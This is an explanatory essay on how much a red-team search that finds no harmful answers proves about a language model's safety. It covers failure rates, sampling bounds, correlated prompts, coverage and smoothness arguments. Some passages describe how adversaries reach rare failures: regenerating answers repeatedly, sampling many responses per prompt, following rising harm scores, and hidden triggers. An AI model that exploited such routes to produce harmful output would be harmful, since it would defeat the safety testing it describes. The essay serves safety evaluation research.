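# Smoothness and coverage assumptions in concluding safety from unsuccessful red-teaming

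## What is inferred when red-teaming finds nothing

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make an AI system behave badly. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the inputs are prompts, and bad behaviour might be giving instructions for making a poison or producing a stream of abuse. A developer might try 10,000 prompts on such a model, see no harmful answer, and report that the model is safe.

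The developer has a clean result, meaning the outcome of a test or search in which no failure turned up. "Safe" could then stand for any of four conclusions:

- No failures exist: there is no prompt whatever that draws a harmful answer.
- Failures are rare in the test. Another 10,000 prompts from the same source would produce few or none.
- Failures are rare in use, when the prompts come from the public and not from the developer.
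- Failures are hard for an adversary to find, even one who wants a harmful answer and keeps trying.

A model with no failures would satisfy every conclusion on the list. If a model has any failures, some of the conclusions can be true while others are false. For example, a model might answer harmfully to only one ordinary prompt in a hundred million, yet a patient hobbyist could still get a harmful answer from it within an afternoon. Or it might pass every prompt in an English test and fail often for people who write in another language.

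Red-teaming can prove that a model can give a harmful answer by finding one, but it cannot prove that no such answer exists. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stressed this limit after a workshop on AI testing. CSET also noted that people often hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance about the outcome, when it only means that someone will try to measure safety.

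The 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this definition leaves open which flaws testers should look for, who should look for them, and whether the exercise is enough to establish safety. They reviewed six publicly reported exercises and found little common practice. In some, testers who were short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to provoke. When such an exercise finds no harms of the harder kinds, the reason may be only that few testers tried to provoke them.

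### Failures, rates and distances

The failure set contains every input on which the system behaves badly. "No failures exist" means that this set is empty, and the other three conclusions concern its size or position. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) sets out the two relevant quantities for image classifiers, where the failure set E contains every image that the classifier mislabels. Both quantities also apply to other systems.

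One quantity is the failure rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution lands in the failure set E. The other is the distance to the nearest failure, d(x, E), which is how far one must change an ordinary input x, on some stated measure of distance, before the system fails. A small failure rate does not guarantee a large distance, because the failure set can be thin and still pass close to almost every ordinary input. This happens with adversarial examples, such as images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. For text, one candidate measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, which CSET suggested for comparing the prompts that defeat different versions of a model. Distance is only a partial guide to how hard a failure is to find, because a failure may be a few characters away and the adversary may not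 know which characters to change.

The failure set also depends on how answers are scored. A stricter judge counts more answers as harmful, which enlarges the set even if the model stays the same. Kaur (2026) therefore argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone.

A failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs. The test distribution gives the probability of each input in testing, and the deployment distribution gives its probability in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. If the car fails only in snow, its failure rate is close to zero on the test distribution but close to one for a buyer in a region where nearly every trip involves snow, even though the failure set is the same.

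The 10,000 prompts could also have come from random sampling, where the tester draws inputs at random from a distribution, or from adversarial search, where the tester picks each input to provoke a failure, usually based on the answers so far. If 10,000 independent random draws produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 3 in 10,000. An adversarial search supports no such bound, because its prompts are not drawn from a fixed distribution. Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, as a single trial. That trial may still be strong evidence of safety if the expert would probably have broken an unsafe model.

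### Rates per prompt and per answer

The discussion so far has assumed that a given input either always fails or never does. But language models usually choose each word by a random draw from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently models refuse the same harmful request. He put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, it changed for 5 to 12% of them, which Larsen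 attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. These percentages may not hold for much larger models.

Each prompt x therefore has its own failure probability, p(x), the chance that one answer to it is harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated these probabilities and found that many are small but nonzero, including for prompts that the model nearly always refuses. This gives two failure rates to report. The rate per answer is the average of p(x) over the distribution of prompts. The rate per prompt is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds some threshold. The failure set of a model that samples its answers needs the same threshold to be well defined.

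Two models can both give harmful answers 1% of the time, even if one always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, while the other fails 1% of the time on every prompt. A test that samples one answer per prompt cannot tell them apart. With a hundred answers per prompt, the first model still fails on 1% of prompts, but the second gives at least one harmful answer on about 63% of them. A user who can keep regenerating answers can eventually get a harmful one from the second model on any prompt.

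Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that researchers confused these quantities when comparing attack methods. One published comparison counted a method as successful on a prompt if any of 392 answers was harmful, but gave the rival method a single answer. If a prompt has a 0.01 probability of failure per answer, the probability of at least one failure in 392 answers is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. Some testers now use this effect deliberately. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes holding a prompt fixed and searching through the model's many possible answers.

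Published safety reports can also fail to separate the rate of harmful responses per prompt from the rate per response. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

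The developer with 10,000 clean answers faces the same question. Sampling one answer to each of 10,000 prompts tests broadly but would easily miss a prompt that produces a failure 1 time in 100. Sampling 100 answers to each of 100 prompts would probably expose such a prompt, if it were among the 100.

### Smoothness and coverage

Red-teamers cannot try every prompt, so any conclusion about the untested ones needs an assumption that links them to the tested ones. Random sampling provides one such link, and another is smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs produce similar behaviour.

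To make this exact, give every input x a badness score f(x) between 0 and 1, and count the input as a failure when its score is 0.5 or more. The score is smooth, in the sense that mathematicians call Lipschitz, if there is a constant L such that for any two inputs x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the distance between them. The score can change by at most L for each unit of distance. Suppose L is 2 and a tested input scores 0.1. To reach 0.5 the score must rise by 0.4, which takes a distance of at least 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. Every input closer than 0.2 to the tested one is therefore safe, although nobody has tried it. If L were 20, the safe distance would shrink to 0.02.

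The argument is sound, but it requires information that is hard to obtain. The tester must know L, and computing the smallest valid L for a neural network is NP-hard (*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, 2018), which makes it infeasible in practice for large networks. The tester must also choose how to measure distance between prompts, which are strings of symbols with no natural geometry. Adding the word "not" barely changes a string but reverses its meaning. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving each prompt numerical coordinates, and it states explicitly that its smoothness claims apply to distances between coordinates, not to edits to the text. Finally, the tester must know the score f(x) itself. If f(x) is the prompt's failure probability, one refusal does not show that it is as low as 0.1.

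Coverage is how fully the tested inputs reach every part of the input space that matters. Combined with smoothness, it can guarantee safety. If the inputs are the points of a square with sides of length 1, divided into 16 equal square boxes, no point is more than 0.18 from the centre of its box. If the Lipschitz constant L is 2 and the 16 centres all score 0.1 or less, the whole square is safe. With L at 20, the same guarantee requires 1,296 boxes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method of testing neural networks that uses this principle and amounts to an exhaustive search once the boxes are small enough relative to L.

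For language models, coverage usually means something looser. Munshi and colleagues rate each prompt on two scales, how indirect the request is and how much authority the writer claims, and divide the resulting square into 625 cells. They measure coverage as the share of cells that contain at least one tested prompt. With 15,000 queries each on Llama-3-8B, a search designed to spread out filled 63% of the cells and random prompting filled about 5%, so the number of tests is evidently a poor measure of coverage. Even a full grid would not show that the tests covered the range of possible prompts, because two scales leave out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another.

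### One block or many dots

How strongly an unsuccessful red-teaming effort supports a conclusion of safety depends on the shape of the set of failing inputs as well as its size. Software testers have long treated the two separately. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the failure rate (size) from the failure pattern (shape), and illustrates the patterns with a square of possible inputs in which the failing inputs form a block, a strip or scattered points.

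In the same square with sides of length 1, failures covering 1% of the area could form a single region or be scattered like isolated points. In the first arrangement, they fill one 0.1 by 0.1 block near the middle, with its sides parallel to those of the square. Except at the block's edge, each failing input has only failing neighbours. In the second arrangement, they fill 10,000 dots, each 0.001 by 0.001, scattered haphazardly without overlapping. The dots stand in for isolated points because a short step from any of them reaches safe inputs.

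Each random draw from either square has a 1% chance of hitting a failure, however the failures are arranged, so 100 draws find none with probability 0.37 and 300 draws find none with probability 0.05.

An even grid of a hundred tests, spaced 0.1 apart in both directions, places at least one test inside the block wherever the block lies. Against the dots, the same grid does no better than random draws and misses every dot about 37% of the time.

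An adversary who starts from an ordinary input and makes small changes will instead find the dots more easily than the block. In the square with the dots, a typical input has a failure within about 0.005, and random changes of roughly that size will hit one after a hundred or so attempts. In the square with the block, the nearest failure is typically about 0.3 away, so small changes find nothing. The adversary could still reach the block by a longer route if the badness score rises on the way there, because each step can then follow the slope, whereas a dot with sharp edges has no slope around it to follow.

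Views of what a clean result supports differ largely in what they assume about how failures are arranged among possible inputs. One view is that a large enough random sample suffices, because it bounds the failure rate however the failures are arranged. Another, which Munshi and colleagues state for language models, is that failures fill extended regions, so a broad search will hit them if they exist. A third, which Srivastava develops mathematically, is that failures can be too scattered for any feasible search to find, or hidden behind a trigger, which is an input feature that switches on bad behaviour that is otherwise absent.

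## The view that a large clean sample is enough

The case for relying on a large random sample is that it needs no assumption about how failures are arranged. Each draw hits a failure with probability equal to the failure rate, whether the failures form one block or 10,000 scattered points. A tester who samples prompts at random therefore doesn't need a measure of distance, a Lipschitz constant or any knowledge of how the model works.

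Sampling also avoids the main difficulty of covering a space with a grid. With L at 20, guaranteeing safety in the square took 1,296 boxes, 36 to a side. With ten coordinates instead of two, boxes of the same width would number 36¹⁰, or more than 3 quadrillion, and ten coordinates would describe a prompt only very crudely. The number of random draws needed to bound a failure rate does not depend on the number of coordinates. The grid gives a stronger guarantee, though, because it rules out every failure, while a sample only bounds how common failures can be.

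The draws must be independent and come from the distribution whose failure rate the tester wants to know. The model must stay the same throughout, and the tester must recognise a failure when one occurs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of inputs. One random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

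(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, and the prompts are treated as independent draws from a larger population of such requests, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers in that population is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, and with no harmful answers the bound is 0.14%, or about 1 in 701.

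The 95% confidence level describes the test, in that a model with a failure rate of 0.57% or more has at most a 5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. The probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.57% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible high and low failure rates were before the test.

Safety engineers relied on this calculation long before chatbots existed. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and it had a simulator that could produce demands representative of real operation. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the calculation gives 4,603 demands without a failure.

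Littlewood and Wright were mainly concerned with what to do after a failure. A developer who fixes the fault and repeats the same test often enough will eventually pass it, whatever the true failure rate. Under their alternative rule, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the requirement to another 5,635 clean demands after the fix. The problem with repeating the test also arises when an AI developer retrains a model after each failure and reports only the final clean run.

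### From a bound to a prediction

Before releasing a model, a developer may care more about how many failures to expect than about a bound on p. Bayesian statistics can estimate this, but it needs a prior, which is the probability assigned to each failure rate before the test. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, introduced Bayesian formulas for software that has passed every test.

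The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of the clean result, and rescales it so that the total is 1. The resulting density is

(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ,

and its mean is 1/(n + 2). For 520 clean prompts the mean is 0.19%, about a third of the 95% bound. The bound itself hardly changes: the reactor software would need 4,602 clean demands on this method, one fewer than before.

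To find the probability that the next N trials will also be clean, one averages (1 − p)ᴺ over the same density:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

If N equals n, the answer is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same for software that runs continuously. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. The chance of running without failure for ten times as long as the test is about 9%, and for a hundred times as long it is 1%.

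Deployment can easily involve 1,000 times as many prompts as testing. If 10,000 test prompts produced no failures and the public then sends 10 million, the probability of no failures in deployment is 10,001/10,010,001, or about 1 in 1,000. The expected number of failures is about 1,000. A developer might accept 1,000 rude answers among 10 million, but not 1,000 usable poison recipes.

Much of this pessimism comes from the uniform prior. Before any testing, it assigns a 50% chance to a failure rate above 50%, which few people would believe of a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, pointed out that there is no unique mathematical way to represent ignorance. An assessor could instead treat each factor of ten as equally likely, so that a rate between 1 in 10 and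 1 in 100 is as probable as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If this prior extends down to 1 in a billion, the chance that all 10 million prompts are clean, given 10,000 clean tests, is about 37%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior. But the same prior put that chance at about 19% before the first test, so much of the 37% comes from the prior rather than the tests.

A prior that allows for perfection changes the prediction even more. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, considered a program with a 90% chance of containing no defect, which therefore has at least a 90% chance of running without failure however long people use it. Such a prior may be reasonable for a short program, but it is much harder to defend for a language model, given the small but nonzero failure probabilities that Jones and colleagues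 found.

The rule of three is appealing largely because it needs no prior, but it does not give a prediction for a period of use. Going from "the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000" to "the public will probably see no failures" requires a belief about very low failure rates that the test could not check.

### What a clean benchmark supports

Kaur argues that the value of a clean benchmark result depends on the failure rate the tester is worried about, and opposes both treating such a result as proof of safety and dismissing it as nearly worthless. Kaur works for a security company, but anyone can recompute the figures from two short formulas.

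The first formula is (1 − p)ⁿ again, now read as the probability of false certification: the chance that a model with failure rate p passes anyway. The second compares a model that fails at rate p with one that fails half as often, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. A clean result is less likely from the worse model by the factor

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

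and the odds between the two hypotheses shift by the same factor.

| Failure rate p | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
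| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A clean run on AdvBench is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, since it shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 towards a model that fails half as often. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 the factor is only 1.3, and more than half of the models that fail that often would pass. For rarer harms, the test provides almost no evidence beyond the upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean trials, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same number for critical errors in reading financial documents.

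How large a shift in the odds is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator should ask for a hundredfold shift, which requires 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, 92,097 for 1 in 10,000 and 921,028 for 1 in 100,000. Kaur assumes that a feasible benchmark has at most 100,000 prompts, and concludes that developers should rest the case for safety in the last of these categories on other kinds of evidence. A developer who generates and scores prompts automatically could exceed that assumed limit, but would face the same problem with rarer failures.

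Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than bounding one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model, whereas 299 prompts without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. These figures assume prompts drawn at random. A skilled search that breaks most unsafe models and few safe ones can supply much more evidence per attempt.

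### Tests that resemble one another

The calculations so far treat every prompt as an independent trial, but critics object that many prompts are near copies of one another. Benchmark authors often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be as informative as the actual ones. If n prompts fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then

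effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts were really 52 requests in 10 wordings each. If the wordings of a request always succeeded or failed together (ρ = 1), the test would contain 52 independent trials and the 95% bound would be 5.6%, ten times the original. If the correlation were only 0.1, the effective number of trials would be 520/1.9, or about 274, and the rule of three would give about 1.1%. Kaur warns that using the effective number in this way is approximate. The fuller beta-binomial calculation, which lets each request have its own failure rate, gives about 0.8% with the same numbers.

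Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted benchmark prompts to numerical coordinates to measure their similarity. They found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark they examined, including sets of adversarial prompts, which people often write around a weakness they already know. In their tests on two small language models, the usual method overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. An overstatement of that size would raise the bound for 520 clean prompts to between 0.75% and 3.2%.

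The correction can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which cut the effective number of questions by a factor of 40, to about 130. Repeated answers to one prompt are also correlated. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates that, for measuring a benchmark average, 256 answers to the same problem provide about as much information as two independent observations, and recommends testing new problems instead.

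A tester can apply the correction only if the test contains enough separate groups to estimate ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that some benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and that the standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty with so few.

Correlation between tests usually weakens the evidence from a clean result, but software-reliability researchers have found that it can also make further clean tests lower an assessor's confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled tests in which one failure makes another more likely. At the extreme, all the tests pass or fail together. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands would then pass the whole series with probability 0.9999, whether it contained ten tests or ten million. This could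 happen if the tests were all too easy, or if the scoring method never registered a failure.

Salako and Zhao then calculated the lowest confidence compatible with an assessor's prior beliefs. If the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation, even 5%, this worst-case confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and an assessor begins with these beliefs:

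- 75% that the system is safe, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and independent tests
- 20% that it is unsafe, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and independent tests
- 5% that it is unsafe at the same rate, but its tests all pass or fail together.

Confidence in safety rises from 75% to 90% after 35,000 clean tests, by which point it is very unlikely that the system is unsafe and the tests are independent. But even a safe system should fail about once in 100,000 tests, so a much longer clean run would be surprising unless something were wrong with the tests. Confidence in safety therefore falls to 85% after 100,000 clean tests, 43% after 300,000 and less than 0.1% after a million.

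If the safe system in this example could never fail, confidence would level off at about 94%. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found the same exception for software that may be free of faults. They thought fault-free software was possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving cars, which depend on imperfect machine learning. For the cars, a few isolated failures in a long test could even leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because isolated failures are evidence that the tests can detect failures and that failures do not come in bursts.

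The reversal is a worst-case result, so clean tests are not bad news in general. It appears only after very long clean runs, and an assessor with good grounds to rule out broken or uniformly easy tests can avoid it. The practical lesson for an AI developer is to check that the test can detect a failure before adding another 100,000 prompts.

### The cost of rare failures

Even with independent prompts and perfect scoring, the number of clean trials needed to bound the failure rate below p grows in proportion to 1/p. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, 1 in a million takes about 3 million, and 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion.

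In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied this to aircraft. If a flight-control system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, the average time to its first failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Large samples are easier to collect from language models, because an answer takes seconds and many copies can run in parallel. A developer may be able to test a few million prompts, but scoring the answers is harder to scale. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful answers, a clean result bounds only the failures the judge can detect, so the bound on the true failure rate doubles from about 3/n to about 6/n for n answers. If the judge also raises a false alarm on 1 answer in 10,000, 3 million answers will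 produce about 300 false alarms for people to check.

No clean sample, however large, can distinguish a very low failure rate from zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a sample contains no harmful answers, the exact statistical method always sets the lower limit on the failure rate at zero. Other methods can estimate very low rates with fewer samples, but a developer who relies on direct sampling alone needs ten times as many samples for each tenfold reduction in the upper bound.

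## The view that failures fill regions, so a broad search can rule them out

A random sample with no failures only bounds how common failures are. A tester who believes that failures come in regions of some minimum size can try to rule them out by spacing the tests so that no region of that size fits between them. If every test passes, no such region exists. This conclusion holds however often each input turns up in use, but it depends on the belief about regions, which comes from decades of experience with ordinary software.

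### Blocks, strips and points

In 1996 F. T. Chan and colleagues sorted the failures of numerical programs into block, strip and point patterns. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, give a small programming mistake that produces each one. In slightly simplified form, each program takes two numbers, x and y, and computes a third, z:

| Pattern | Faulty line | What the line should be | Inputs that fail |
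|---|---|---|---|
| Block | `if 0 < x < 10 and 0 < y < 10: z = x` | the same, but with `z = 2*x` | Every pair with both numbers between 0 and 10 |
| Strip | `if y <= 0: z = x - 2*y, else z = x + 2*y` | the same, but with `y <= 1` | Every pair with y above 0 and at most 1, whatever x is |
| Point | `if x mod 4 = 0 and y mod 4 = 0: z = x - y` | the same, but with `z = x + y` | Pairs in which both numbers are multiples of 4, unless y is 0 |

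The strip pattern occurs when a programmer makes the common mistake of putting the boundary between two cases in the wrong place, so every input between the wrong boundary and the right one fails. The point pattern occurs only under a more unusual condition, one that is true of an input and false of all its neighbours.

Chan and colleagues argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) lists several independent studies that support this claim, including one of missile control programs. The most detailed, Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (1993), examined 30 known defects in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Bishop took a failing input, varied two of its numbers at a time while holding the rest fixed, and plotted where the program failed. For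 all 30 defects, the failures filled contiguous regions, many of them angular and elongated.

Bishop also explained why this should be expected. A program is a chain of calculations, and a mistake in one of them usually affects a range of values, not just one. If the earlier calculations are smooth, the inputs that lead to that range form a connected region. If those calculations jump, or rise and fall, one mistake can cause failures in several separate regions.

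More recently, Ahmad and Oriol ran an automatic tester on 4,000 classes (units of code) from 106 Java packages (*Evaluation of ADFD and ADFD+ techniques*, 2014). They found failures in 57 classes, of which 50 had strips, 1 had a block, 2 had points and 4 had a mixture. These results support the view less strongly than they appear to. They classified failures by counting adjacent failing values and called any run of 50 or more a strip, so a method that crashes on every negative number counts as having a strip. They tested only methods that take one or two numbers. Their tool also had just five seconds to find a first failure and favoured extreme values, which they thought might explain why strips were so common.

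More generally, this evidence is skewed towards large regions, because it describes failures that testers found, and testers find large regions sooner than small ones. Bishop acknowledged that many of the reactor defects were large faults found during development, and so were unlike the faults that remain in finished software. The failures that matter after a clean search are the ones it missed, and those are more likely to be small or scattered than the known ones.

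### Spreading the tests apart

If failing inputs cluster together, so do safe ones, and a test right beside one that passed will probably pass too. Adaptive random testing spreads tests out to avoid this waste. In its original form, it starts with a random input. Before each later test, it generates a few random candidates, usually ten, and measures the distance from each to the nearest test already run. It then runs the candidate with the largest distance and discards the rest.

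Chen and colleagues tested 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. For most of the programs, adaptive random testing needed 30 to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. But the gains varied by program, from about 1% to 52% according to Huang and colleagues.

Even the best possible method of this kind could not do much better. Chen and Merkel proved in 2008 that a tester who knows the failing region's exact size, shape and orientation, but not its location, still needs on average at least half as many tests as random testing does. For example, random draws take 100 tests on average to hit the block that covers 1% of a square. An even grid of 100 tests has one test inside the block. That test is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so the grid finds the block after about 50 tests on average. The grid's larger advantage is that a clean result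 rules the block out, which a clean random sample of the same size cannot do.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, doubted that the method was worth using. They criticized earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs that failed unrealistically often. Their own study used 3,727 programs with small artificial changes and nearly ten trillion tests. With a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. It was also very slow because it compares every candidate with every earlier test. With ten candidates for each test, choosing 10,000 tests takes about 500 million distance calculations. On a simple triangle-classification program, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long.

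In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) conceded that time matters more than the number of tests. His group's version of the method, built for object-oriented programs, usually needed fewer tests to find the first fault but took 1.6 times as long. But Meyer distrusted any conclusion drawn from artificial faults. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign is easy to automate, and he doubted that it resembles the logic errors that programmers make. This objection also applies to the 12 programs in the original trial and to most later research. Huang and colleagues report that by the end of 2017, more than 55 studies of the method had used artificial faults and only 12 had found real ones.

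The complaint about speed matters less for language models, which may need several seconds to answer a prompt. Huang and colleagues recommend adaptive random testing when choosing a test takes much less time than running it. The number of coordinates is a more serious obstacle. In *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested two variants of a faster version of the method on simulated block-shaped failure regions in up to ten dimensions. Both variants clearly beat random testing in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, one only matched random testing and the other did worse.

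### What smoothness guarantees

The software studies describe what failures are usually like. A known Lipschitz bound on the badness score would prove that inputs near a failure score almost as badly.

Suppose each input has some number of coordinates, all between 0 and 1. Two coordinates give a square of possible inputs, three a cube, and ten a ten-dimensional cube. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance between two inputs be their largest difference in any one coordinate. The Lipschitz constant L is 5, an input fails if it scores 0.5 or more, and no tested input has scored above 0.3.

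Any failure scores at least 0.2 more than any tested input, so the Lipschitz bound puts it at least 0.2/5 = 0.04 away.

Each test therefore clears a square or cube with sides of length 0.08. Since 1/0.08 is 12.5, a grid that clears the whole space needs 13 points along each axis. If the points sit in the middle of 13 equal intervals, every input is within 0.039 of a test in each coordinate. The grid has 13² = 169 points in two dimensions and 13¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹, in ten. A thousand copies of a model, each answering one prompt a second, would take more than four years to run the ten-dimensional grid.

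Smoothness also gives serious failures a minimum size. If an input scores 0.7, the score cannot drop below 0.5 within a distance of 0.2/5 = 0.04, so the input is at the center of a failing cube with sides of 0.08 (or part of one, if it is near the edge of the space). In two dimensions, this cube is a square with an area of 0.0064. In ten dimensions, its sides are the same length, but its volume is only 0.08¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹. A million random draws would have roughly a 1 in 93,000 chance of hitting it. A very broad search can therefore miss failures even when they fill regions.

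| Number of coordinates | Tests in the covering grid | Volume of the failing cube | Random draws for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 169 | 0.0064 | 467 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 0.0005 | about 5,850 |
| 5 | 371,293 | 0.000003 | about 914,000 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |

Random draws need only two to three times as many tests as the grid, however many dimensions there are. Nearly all the difficulty of a broad search comes from the number of dimensions, and arranging the tests more cleverly does little to reduce it.

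Severe failures are also easier to rule out than mild ones. The worst possible failure, with a score of 1, lies in a failing cube with sides of 0.2, so a grid of 5 points per axis is enough to detect it. In ten dimensions that is about 9.8 million tests, which a large developer could run. A failure that scores exactly 0.5 may be an isolated point, because the score can fall away from it on every side. A tester using the 13-point grid can rule out such mild failures only by checking that no score is above 0.3. If the tester records only whether each input passed or failed, the same grid rules out failures that score 0.7 or more but can miss milder ones.

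Whether a model has a usable value of L at all depends on its architecture.

### Climbing from mild to severe behaviour

An adversarial search can use the scores to find a failure with far fewer tests than a grid. An input must be at least 0.6/5 = 0.12 away from the one that scores 0.7 before its score can fall to 0.1, so inputs that score 0.1 or more fill a cube at least 0.24 wide. That is three times the width of the failing cube, and in ten dimensions its volume is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as large. Random draws would take about 93 billion tests on average to hit the failing cube, but only about 1.6 million to hit the larger one.

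If ordinary inputs score close to zero, a score of 0.1 suggests that something worse may be nearby. The tester can then nudge each of the ten coordinates up and down, which takes 20 tests, move a short way in the directions that raised the score, and repeat. With steps of 0.01 and a score that rises steadily, this search takes a few hundred tests. Red-teamers do something similar by hand when they notice that a refusal inadvertently revealed a detail and ask for more in the same manner. Attackers can use the same method, so if a smooth model has a severe failure, either a tester or an attacker may find it.

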